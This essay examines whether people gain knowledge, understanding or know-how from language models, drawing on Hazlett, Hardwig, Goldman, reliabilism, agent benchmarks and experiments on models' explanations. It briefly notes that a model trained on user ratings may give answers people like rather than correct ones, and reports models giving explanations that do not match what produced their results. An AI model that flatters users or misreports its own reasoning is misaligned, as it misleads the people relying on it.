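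Grimm, who once thought that understanding could not be passed on by telling someone the cause, now argues that even slight understanding counts, just as a mild case of flu is still a case of flu. Someone who hears that a dish is spicy because the cook put jalapeños in it may know nothing of the chemistry, but they can rule out other causes and have somewhere to start if they want to learn more.

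Hazlett examines five arguments that telling cannot pass on understanding and rejects all of them. Some rest on confusing understanding with what accompanies it. One such argument appeals to the "a-ha!" feeling, which nobody can pass on by testimony. Hazlett replies that the feeling results from understanding. A driver whose car is lurching has it *because* he has just understood that the parking brake is on, and people understand plenty of things without feeling anything. Hazlett makes the same reply about abilities. We can predict the effects of a climate policy because we understand why the climate is changing, so the ability results from the understanding. People can also gain some abilities just by being told, as Hannah did with the door code.

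Another argument is that understanding requires direct acquaintance with its object, which nobody can get from testimony. But historians understand the Industrial Revolution, and it is hard to say what being acquainted with it would mean. Finally, some philosophers argue that testimony consists of propositions, while people often understand things through maps, diagrams and models. Hazlett thinks this argument oversimplifies testimony. People also show each other pictures, draw comparisons and answer questions. Explanations are often conversations, which matters for language models because a reader can keep asking one to explain a step differently.

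These replies show that telling can sometimes pass on understanding. Nobody can see a connection for you, but that is only a weak reason to think understanding can't be passed on. As Hazlett says, nobody can believe a fact for you either, and people still learn facts from one another.

Someone who still can't handle a changed case after hearing the explanation has not understood very well, whether Hills's abilities are part of understanding or only result from it. An explanation usually requires more background than the bare fact, so a listener can easily take in the fact and miss the connection. Understanding can therefore come with a model's statements, though for many readers and results it does not.

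Someone can also understand a thing and still depend on the person who explained it. Hazlett notes that if I accept your explanation because I think you are credible, I may refer anyone who challenges it to you, and blame you if it turns out to be wrong. I might be able to adapt your explanation to new cases but have little to say in its defence.

### The number 385

Suppose the librarian will invite members at random. If n of them reply and those who reply are typical, the margin of error is:

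e = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true share of members who would use the library on Sundays. In about 95% of such samples, the result falls within e of the true share, which is where the 1.96 comes from. She doesn't know p, so the cautious choice is the value that makes the margin widest, p = 0.5. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25. For a margin of five percentage points, or 0.05, she needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2

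She cannot get a fraction of a reply, so she rounds up to 385.

None of this is visible in the number alone. For example, 385 is the number of replies the librarian needs, not the number of people to invite. If only 20% of members answer surveys, she has to invite 385 / 0.2 = 1,925 people. If she mistakes 385 for the number of invitations, she will get about 77 replies and a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

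Now suppose a small branch with 500 members wants its own survey. In such a small group, each reply covers a noticeable part of the whole membership, so she needs fewer of them:

384.2 / (1 + 383.2 / 500) = 217.5

The branch needs 218 replies. Without the formula, she could not get from 385 to 218, and she might not suspect that the size of the membership matters, since size hardly matters in a large population.

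Her director then asks for a margin of three points. The margin is squared in the formula, so she needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² = 1,067.1, or 1,068 replies. It would be natural to scale 385 up in proportion, but that gives 642 replies and a margin of nearly four points.

The director also wants to know whether parents want Sunday opening more than other members do, and to measure the difference to within five points. The error in each group's result affects the difference, so the 0.25 in the formula becomes 0.25 + 0.25, and she needs 769 replies from *each* group. If she had split her original 385 replies evenly between the groups, the margin on the difference would have been about ten points.

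Someone who has only the number can do none of this. But the librarian still has the language model. She has to think of the question herself, but if she tells the model that a fifth of members reply, that the branch has 500 members or that the director wants a comparison, it can give her the right figure each time. Like the baker who asks for a second script, she gets a new result instead of adapting the old one, and the survey may go just as well.

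Deciding what to ask can be harder than doing the arithmetic. Suppose she asks how many replies she needs from the branch and gets 218, then asks separately how many invitations 218 replies will take at a 20% response rate. The correct answer is 1,090, but the branch has only 500 members. She can see that something is wrong without knowing any statistics, but she has to compare the two numbers. If she invites everybody, she can expect about 100 replies and a margin of error of nearly nine points.

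Another problem, easier to miss, is that the formula covers only chance in who ends up in the sample. Suppose 60% of the members who reply want Sunday opening, but only 45% of those who ignore the survey do. With a 20% response rate, the true share is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%. Her survey will show about 60%, with a margin of five points, and sending more invitations won't help. Every figure the model gave her could be correct, and she would still wrongly tell the director that most members want the change.

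She can also get this warning from a model. If she asks what might go wrong with her survey, a good answer will include the people who don't reply. A good model's output may include them even if she doesn't ask, so she can partly delegate the choice of question. She still has to recognise which warnings apply to her library. She might know, for example, that her email list leaves out most of the older members who visit on weekdays. And if something changes next month, when she has no conversation open, she has to notice that the change affects the number.

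Hills's list covers explaining things and drawing conclusions but omits asking questions. Catherine Elgin's account of understanding includes the ability to "raise questions, frame potentially fruitful inquiries". Having a model makes this ability more important to the librarian and working out the numbers herself less important. She needs to know only that the figure depends on the margin she wants, how many groups she will compare, the size of the membership if it is small, and who actually replies. Someone could explain this to her in a few minutes without any algebra, so she could get most of the understanding she needs by being told, provided somebody thinks to tell her.

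### Predictions a scientist cannot explain

A scientist may know exactly which questions to put to an AI system and still be unable to explain its answers. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, offers an account of what such a person understands. On this account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if:

- they have the skills to manipulate the system or its parts robustly and successfully to achieve their goals; and
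- they are responsible, in the sense of deserving praise, for having gained those skills.

Stuart's account of understanding requires skills because people have many abilities that involve no understanding. A person with better eyesight sees more detail in an X-ray but doesn't understand X-rays any better. A radiologist has learned to scan the image, classify what is there and judge whether it is a tumour. People acquire these task-specific skills through practice and use them deliberately. A skill is better developed the more reliably it works when circumstances change.

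Pragmatic understanding need not rest on a correct theory. Early chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. They could still control combustion and measure what went in and came out, and Stuart credits them with pragmatic understanding. Their skill was much more robust than Susie's way of annoying Joe, which fails when somebody hands her a cigarette and she has no packet to tap.

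Like most philosophers, Stuart holds that current AI systems cannot be responsible for what they do, and therefore denies that they have pragmatic understanding. But people can gain it by learning to use such systems. Stuart also thinks a laboratory can have it as a group, by combining a program's abilities with the skills and responsibility of its human members.

To test the account, imagine a biochemist who has worked for years with AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. The program gives each part of a prediction a confidence score. She has learned when not to trust a high score, which predictions to check in the laboratory first, and which changes to a protein are likely to have the effect she wants. But she cannot explain why the program predicts one shape and not another, or why the protein folds that way.

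She meets both of Stuart's conditions. By Hills's standard she does not understand why the protein has its shape, since she can't give the explanation in her own words or in any others. Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, argues that we have the concept of understanding why in order to identify good explainers, and a student who wanted an explanation of protein folding should ask someone else. I see no conflict, because Stuart and Hills describe different accomplishments. The biochemist can apply the predictions, adapt her methods to a new protein, notice when a prediction fails and build further experiments on the ones that hold up. But if somebody challenges a prediction, she can defend it only by citing her checks and the accuracy of similar predictions.

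A new colleague who enters a protein's sequence and accepts whatever shape the program predicts will do as well as she does while the predictions are good. But he relies on the program's ability and has little skill of his own, so he will do worse than she does when a prediction is bad.

It is less clear whether the biochemist understands proteins or only the program. Stuart argues that a skilled user primarily understands the tool, and derivatively whatever they use it on. We could test how much she understands about proteins by taking the program away. If she can still make good guesses about how a change will affect an unfamiliar protein, she has learned something about proteins. If she can't, she is more like a driver who can find the way only with satellite navigation. For the same reason, Stuart seems too generous in saying that any laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic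 understanding of protein folding. A laboratory that started using it last week may have almost none.

The condition about praise is harder to defend than the one about skill. Hazlett imagines somebody downloading an ability into their brain, as a character in *The Matrix* learns kung fu. If a second biochemist got all her abilities this way, she would handle every new protein as well as the first, but by Stuart's definition she would have no pragmatic understanding, because she did nothing to earn those abilities.

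Stuart's reason for the condition is that understanding is an achievement. In Hazlett's counterexample, you come home to find your pillow in shreds and your dog nibbling on a scrap of it, and you understand at once, with no effort, why the pillow is in pieces. Stuart allows that very easy tasks may involve a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise. But then praise seems to depend on how much a person has accomplished, not on whether they understand. Someone deciding whether to rely on the biochemist needs to know whether she has the skill, and her years of practice matter mainly as evidence that she does.

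## What language models themselves can do and explain

The four-step argument starts from the premise that a language model provides a set of statements, which was roughly true of the first chatbots. But someone who gives an agent a job may get back finished work. They then benefit from an ability as well as information, whether or not they understand any of it.

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) applies Ryle's distinction to programs such as the baker's script. A fixed value, like the weight of flour in one loaf, is knowledge-that. The procedure that adds up the orders is know-how, and the machine that reads it can also carry it out. The paper describes code as the first medium of this kind, but Jacquard looms were already following punched cards two centuries ago. The script gives the baker's computer all the instructions it needs, but it doesn't make the baker any better at writing scripts.

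### Freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures how much real freelance work AI agents can complete. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human graders compare the agent's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

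At the launch, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. About eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, set to high effort, scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Anthropic's table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

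These numbers don't mean that AI can do 41% of freelancers' work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. A client who sends a complete brief with all the right files has already done part of the job. Still, an agent that delivers 99 acceptable projects has done much more than make statements.

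An agent that can do some of these projects may not *know how* to do them, because ability alone is not know-how. *Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of the logic of knowledge, points out that people can digest food, but it would be odd to say that they know how to. Ryle would have looked for the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems. The agents do fairly well by that standard, since the projects came from 358 freelancers, probably none of whom could do all the others' work. An agent that fails at most of the projects may still know how to do some of them.

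### Getting it done

The client's knowledge is easier to describe. *Beyond knowing that* uses the notation

Kh(ψ, φ)

to mean that a person knows how to achieve φ given ψ. For the baker, let φ be that she has the right flour total for the week. If ψ is that she has her spreadsheet and a working language model, then she knows how to achieve φ. If ψ is only that she has her spreadsheet and a computer, she doesn't. A programmer would know how in both cases.

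So the baker knows how to get the total worked out, though she doesn't know how to write a program that works it out. This is still know-how, and some people have more of it than others. When you have a house built, for example, it takes some skill to explain what you want and to spot bad work before the builders leave. This know-how also covers more kinds of work than one person could train for. A shopkeeper who can commission work from an agent might get a logo, a price comparison and a short film in one week.

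The difference shows when ψ stops being true. If the company withdraws the model, or a new version misreads the baker's spreadsheet, she has to find another way to get her total, while the programmer carries on. The difference can also show during the work. A programmer who opened the spreadsheet might see that the assistant had entered some orders in dozens and ask about it before writing any code, whereas a client would find out from the result, if at all.

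### Actions and explanations in two experiments

A client usually wants a reason to trust the work, and a language model can give an explanation for almost anything it produces. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori tested whether good explanations and successful actions go together. He ran the experiments in December 2025 and January 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5, and used GPT-5.2 as a check.

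In each round of both tasks, the model received measurements, produced a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, picked a change and received new measurements. One task was to speed up ten small numerical programs by choosing among 12 hints for the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. The model received only rough summaries of what the processor was doing, such as how often it failed to find data in its cache, a small, fast memory. The other task was to improve the training of a small neural network that recognises pictures, by choosing among 24 changes to the settings. In this task, the measurements showed directly whether the network's errors were shrinking and whether training was stable.

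Chacón Sartori measured how often the model's actions improved the outcome and how often its explanations were correct. An explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as the model's hypothesis predicted. For example, the model might hypothesise that a lower learning rate would stabilise training, and the stability measures would then improve.

| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that matched the measurements |
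|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, involving a program called jacobi-2d, the model's explanation was that processing several numbers at once would reduce cache misses. The program got faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so something else must have sped it up. The gain was at most 1.3%, and the success rate measures only whether an action helped, not how much.

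In a neural-network case, the model correctly diagnosed that switching training methods had made training unstable. It then chose a standard remedy, capping the size of each adjustment to the network, but the network's error on test pictures rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

Chacón Sartori uses Ryle's terms to say that the model had know-how without knowledge-that in the compiler task, and the reverse in the neural-network task. This is a little loose, because the explanations were about why performance was poor, which is closer to understanding than to knowledge of a plain fact. In the compiler task, the model had the right action and the wrong mechanism, like a doctor who prescribes aspirin with a mistaken theory of headaches. We would normally say that this doctor knows how to relieve a headache. One could object that the model was more like Susie, who reliably annoys Joe but doesn't know how to,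 because she is wrong about how she does it. But Susie is wrong about which of her actions annoys him, while the model was wrong only about why its action worked.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

In the neural-network task, a user who checks the model's diagnosis and finds it right learns little about whether the model's action will work. Out of every 100 rounds, the diagnosis was correct in 90 and the action succeeded in 60, so both happened in at least 50 rounds and at most 60. After a correct diagnosis, the chance that the action works is therefore between 50/90 and 60/90, or 56% to 67%. Without checking the diagnosis, the user would have estimated 60%.

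In the compiler task, 72 actions in 100 worked but only 41 explanations in 100 were right, so a user who rejected every change with a wrong explanation would have rejected at least 31 working changes in every 100.

Most users can't check an explanation like this and instead judge it by whether it sounds sensible and coherent. Chacón Sartori made the model lay out its reasoning in a fixed format and assumed, without measuring it, that the explanations were equally coherent whether they were right or wrong. If so, coherence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. But an expert might have noticed that some explanations were weaker than others.

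He acknowledges other limits. Two tasks can show that a model's actions and explanations can differ, but not how often they differ in other tasks. He suggests the reversal occurs because the model falls back on rules of thumb from its training when little information is visible, and relies on the measurements when more is. But he didn't vary the amount of visible information within either task, and the tasks also differ in the number of options and in how reliable the available rules of thumb are. The test for a correct explanation is also a proxy, because a measurement can improve by coincidence, or a correct mechanism can have an effect too small to register. He estimates that this makes the rates uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points.

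A simpler account is that problems in training a neural network, like some that mechanics and doctors see, are easy to diagnose and hard to fix. Chacón Sartori replies that if the task were harder overall, both rates should have fallen. This doesn't answer the objection, which is that diagnosis is easier and repair is harder.

An appendix gives further reason to doubt the 72%. When he varied how many past rounds the model could see, the average success rate in the compiler task was only 33.3% with five rounds and 20% with ten. When the models reasoned for longer before answering, mismatches between action and explanation fell from 50% to 20%, but the programs ran no faster. Explanations and results may therefore have to be improved separately.

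### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A correct explanation can also be poor evidence of what else the model can do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

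The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades. The idea behind it is that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find them out. Let f\* be the correct way of sorting examples into those that fit a concept and those that don't. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any person whose answers agree with f\* on S also agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if its own way of sorting, f, satisfies

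f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

It passes the exam that would have been enough for a person, and still gets the concept wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models that could define a concept could also use it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and equally often when asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. They did better at judging whether a given example fitted, getting a little over a quarter of the answers wrong. The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

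The models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which one it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. On a broader test in which models graded their own answers, o3-mini did no better than average.

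These failures would matter to the librarian, who might reasonably take a clear definition of "margin of error" as a sign that the model will apply it correctly to her survey. However, a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people. Ryle's chess player can recite every maxim but can't use them, and most teachers have met students like him. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a model to judge some examples correctly before they credit it with the concept. Under this stricter requirement, later answers were only modestly better. But they give no scores for people on the same tasks, and instead show mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make.

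The seven models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now very old. No one seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones. The method is still useful to anyone who relies on a model, because it is easy to copy. The user asks the model for a definition and then an example, and asks in a new conversation whether the example fits the definition.

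### Whether a model can know anything

As used so far, "know-how" might just be a convenient word for what a model's outputs achieve. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be more than that. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces such disputes to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge in the sense Martin Davies gave the term in 1990, which is narrower than Polanyi's. In Davies's sense, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule is not stated anywhere in it but a single structure inside it produces all the behaviour the rule describes.

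Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use one internal mechanism for everything about the Eiffel Tower. It has tacit knowledge of where the tower is only in the second case. The two networks could give identical answers, but a researcher can tell them apart by altering their internals, since a change to the shared mechanism affects every answer about the tower and a change to a memorised sentence affects only one.

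Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a real language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. Its answers to other questions then changed to match. In one answer, a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

Davies thought that neural networks couldn't have tacit knowledge. He required all inputs about the same thing to share an identical internal feature, and a network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models represent words with similar meanings similarly enough for the same mechanism to process them. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word, since such a structure may involve no beliefs or concepts. The edited model is an example of a stored fact, so it supports the case for tacit knowledge-that more directly than the case for know-how.

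Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit models with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks across many subjects. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which a person has through a mental model of how things in the world behave. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it gave the right answer, a ball on a box, every time. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. The change of words wouldn't have misled someone who pictured the objects. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows how a system could do well at a task without worldly knowledge.

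Yildirim and Paul think models might acquire some of it. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a small language model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the position of every piece from the activity inside the model, and when they altered this internal board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match. But the training took more than a million examples of a very simple world. In one study of ordinary language models, internal representations of colours correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with how people see them.

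*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers may find information inside a model that the model does not use. The Othello and Eiffel Tower experiments partly address this concern, because changing the information changed what the model did.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject the idea that language models have knowledge. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. These are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also argue that no amount of prediction amounts to knowledge of causes. Suppose you see coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red. You can soon predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is making them, or what would stop it.

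The traffic-light argument works well against a system that only observes. It is weaker against an agent that changes a setting and gets the result back, as in Chacón Sartori's experiments. Goddu and colleagues would answer that models aren't really doing anything, because they perform our tasks and have none of their own. The argument then depends on the premise that only an agent with its own purposes can know something. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that critics often call models "just" next-word predictors without saying which critical capacity is missing. Goddu and colleagues name one, but they say little about why know-how in particular should require it.

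Piccinini and Hetherington's *Knowing That as Knowing How* offers a more specific test. It reverses intellectualism by treating knowledge-that as a kind of know-how. On this view, to know a fact is to know how to represent it, keep the representation tied to the fact and use the representation to guide action. Piccinini and Hetherington are writing about animals and people, but one can apply the same test to a model. In the neural-network task, the diagnoses were mostly tied to the facts. But a correct diagnosis made little difference to whether the action worked, so it either didn't guide the action or guided it badly.

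Goddu and colleagues' comparison with an abacus has another problem. Whoever designed the abacus knew how to add, but the people who build a language model may not know how to do what it does. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, that had been found with a Fable model. The people who built the model presumably had no method for finding it. Chuma and colleagues argue that in the strongest proof-finding systems, learned weights steer the search, and nobody can state the judgements those weights encode.

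This is also a problem for anyone who wants to keep the first step of the claim. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes models as reliably passing on information that people have already justified. That description fits a model that tells the librarian she needs 385 replies, but not one that produces the counterexample, which nobody had before. If only a tool's makers and users can have know-how, then the user got the counterexample without anyone knowing how to find it.

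## How to rely on a result one cannot check

The librarian who reads that she needs 385 replies believes something true, but she has no evidence of her own about sample sizes. Unless something else supports her belief, she lacks even knowledge-that, and so do many other people who believe a language model's answers.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

The same worry applies to nearly everything people learn from experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any of them, but life is too short to look into them all. He also doubts that he could ever follow some of the evidence, such as the case for relativity, because he struggled with first-year calculus.

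Philosophers call this epistemic dependence: relying on another's knowledge for a belief one cannot justify from one's own evidence. Hardwig argues that it is often the rational thing to do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An expert has good reasons to believe something, and a layperson does not.
2. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. They may know, for example, that the expert has spent years on the kind of inquiry the question requires.
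3. Without that inquiry, the layperson's own judgement is less likely to be right than the expert's.
4. So it is rational for the layperson to believe the expert, and can be irrational to insist on working it out alone.

Hardwig adds that if we rejected this, we would have to say that people's beliefs become less rational as their society learns more, because each person can check a smaller share of what it knows. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors about her, but then depends on those doctors instead.

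It is harder to say whether the layperson *knows* what the expert has told them. Hardwig discusses a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and groups in five places then searched more than two million pictures and isolated 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows it. He leaves the choice to the reader. The first option is closer to how we talk, since we would say that each author knew what the experiment found. If it is right, the librarian can also know that she needs 385 replies.

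However, Hardwig's chain of authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. The chain for the number 385 ends with the statisticians who worked out the formula, because the model learned from what people wrote about it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits what testimony has produced without the standing of someone who testifies. It also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than who said something or what later cast doubt on it. The librarian may therefore be unable to trace her answer to anybody. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had no chain to trace, since nobody had the evidence before the model produced it.

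*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Hardwig's point and proposes that trust in AI agents should depend on their proven competence, on whether others can show their claims to be false, and on good intellectual conduct. A user who cannot judge the answers needs another way to find out whether a model meets these conditions.

### Evidence a novice can use

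Hardwig described trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it can be better informed than that. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other on a subject the novice cannot judge, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
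- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal qualifications;
- signs that an expert has an interest or a bias;
- the experts' track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as a modest sign of expertise. He warns against giving weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. A language model can reply smoothly to any objection, whether or not the model is right, so this evidence is close to worthless in a conversation with a single model.

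Agreement is worth something only if the experts are to some extent independent. Goldman shows this using the probability of each expert's opinion. Suppose that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. This ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

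If Y is a guru's follower who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold. For instance, it may take some judgement to pick a good guru, in which case a large following is evidence in the guru's favour. This reasoning does not apply to copies of the same language model, because they never picked each other.

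Qualifications are a less reliable guide to the abilities of language models than to those of people. A law degree is informative because people who pass the exams can usually do related things that the exams did not cover. Language models are tested on benchmarks, but Mancoridis and colleagues found that a model can pass a test that would show a person understood a concept, and still misapply that concept.

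To illustrate the influence of interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies paid for by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for those paid for by non-profit organisations. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI systems have an advantage here because they work without social or economic pressures. This seems too generous, because the company that trains a model earns money from its answers. If the company trains it partly on users' ratings, the model may learn to give answers that people like rather than answers that are right.

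Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, hardly anybody could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps giving correct answers to questions like this, a novice can conclude that they have some special way of finding out, without learning what it is. Luck is an unlikely explanation when each question has thousands of possible answers. This kind of evidence carries over best to language models, because a tester can put thousands of questions with known answers to a model in an afternoon, and no human expert would agree to answer that many.

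### When a track record runs out

In 1979 Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. This view, called reliabilism, doesn't require the believer to know how the process works. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood optics. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán applies the idea to algorithms that nobody can follow step by step. On this account, an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and we can use indicators such as formal methods and measures of performance to tell that it is reliable.

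If this is right, the librarian's belief is justified as long as the model reliably answers questions like hers. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think that if she is going to act on the belief, she also needs reasons that she herself possesses. Usually an institution has to divide the work of supplying those reasons. For example, the city's statistics office might test the model and tell library staff which questions they can safely ask it.

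Both views depend on what counts as a question like hers. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model has no single reliability, because people use it for different things. For ordinary software, the probability of failure is

Σ P(x) F(x)

where P(x) is how often a user makes request x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on that request and 0 if it doesn't. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, so F(x) becomes a probability. Suppose a model gets 99% of routine questions about sample sizes right, but only 70% of unusual ones. A librarian who asks an unusual question one time in 20 will get a wrong answer about 2.5% of the time. For a researcher whose questions are unusual two times in five, the figure is 12.6%. The model and its benchmark score are the same for both of them.

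A user cannot work out a model's failure rate by counting its known blunders. Zhao cites a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2.

A good record can stop applying without anybody noticing. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included parts that had worked well on the Ariane 4. But the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number the software could store.

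The baker has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If her script has been right for 50 weeks, she can be 95% confident only that it goes wrong in fewer than about 6% of weeks. Even this assumes that future weeks will be like past ones, and they won't be once the assistant starts entering orders in dozens.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection to reliabilism about algorithms. Suppose a face-recognition program with an excellent record wrongly places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Humphreys held that one error this serious can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable, even if its success rate has hardly changed. Durán replies that such errors happen when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate, so the remedy is better indicators. Formal verification of the reused software would have revealed the problem with Ariane 5.

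Humphreys's rule looks too strict, since we don't always stop trusting a human expert after one grave mistake. But how far people can justifiably rely on a track record does depend on how much harm an error would do. Police could reasonably use the program to decide whom to interview, and a court could still refuse to convict anyone on its output alone.

Lange considers when a user should override a system that has a better record than their own. According to the view he calls AI preemptionism, the answer is never: the system's output should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing in a worse judgement only lowers accuracy. Lange prefers to treat the output as one strong reason among others. On his account, the user should defer by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if:

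- the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees; or
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

The librarian can apply the last condition because she knows that her email list leaves out most of her older members, information the model may lack. The first condition is harder for her, because a novice may be unable to tell that a question lies outside the validated area. Her question about the branch with 500 members seems to her like the same question about a smaller library. To know which record applies, she needs some of the understanding that the record was supposed to replace.

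A system may also perform differently after an update or on a new subject, as the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. If everyone stopped checking because the system had become reliable, nobody would find out when it stopped being reliable. Idrissi therefore wants independent audits to continue, to catch errors and keep the evidence of reliability up to date.

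### Results that anyone can check

A self-checking result is hard to find, but a non-expert can confirm it directly once they have it, so the track record of its source doesn't matter. Suppose you want to know which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,051. If you try dividing by each prime number in turn, you will succeed on the 23rd attempt. But if a language model tells you that the numbers are 83 and 97, you can check the answer with a single multiplication.

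RSA, a widely used method of encryption, depends on large numbers being extremely slow to factor. Its inventors' company once published a set of challenge numbers for people to factor. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that Eric Lu had factored one with 260 digits, or 862 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) recounts how Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, then broke the record again using Claude and idle graphics processors. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors.

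A laptop can multiply the factors of RSA-896 in a fraction of a second. You can do part of the check on paper. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A wrong pair of factors could pass this test by luck, but not the full multiplication.

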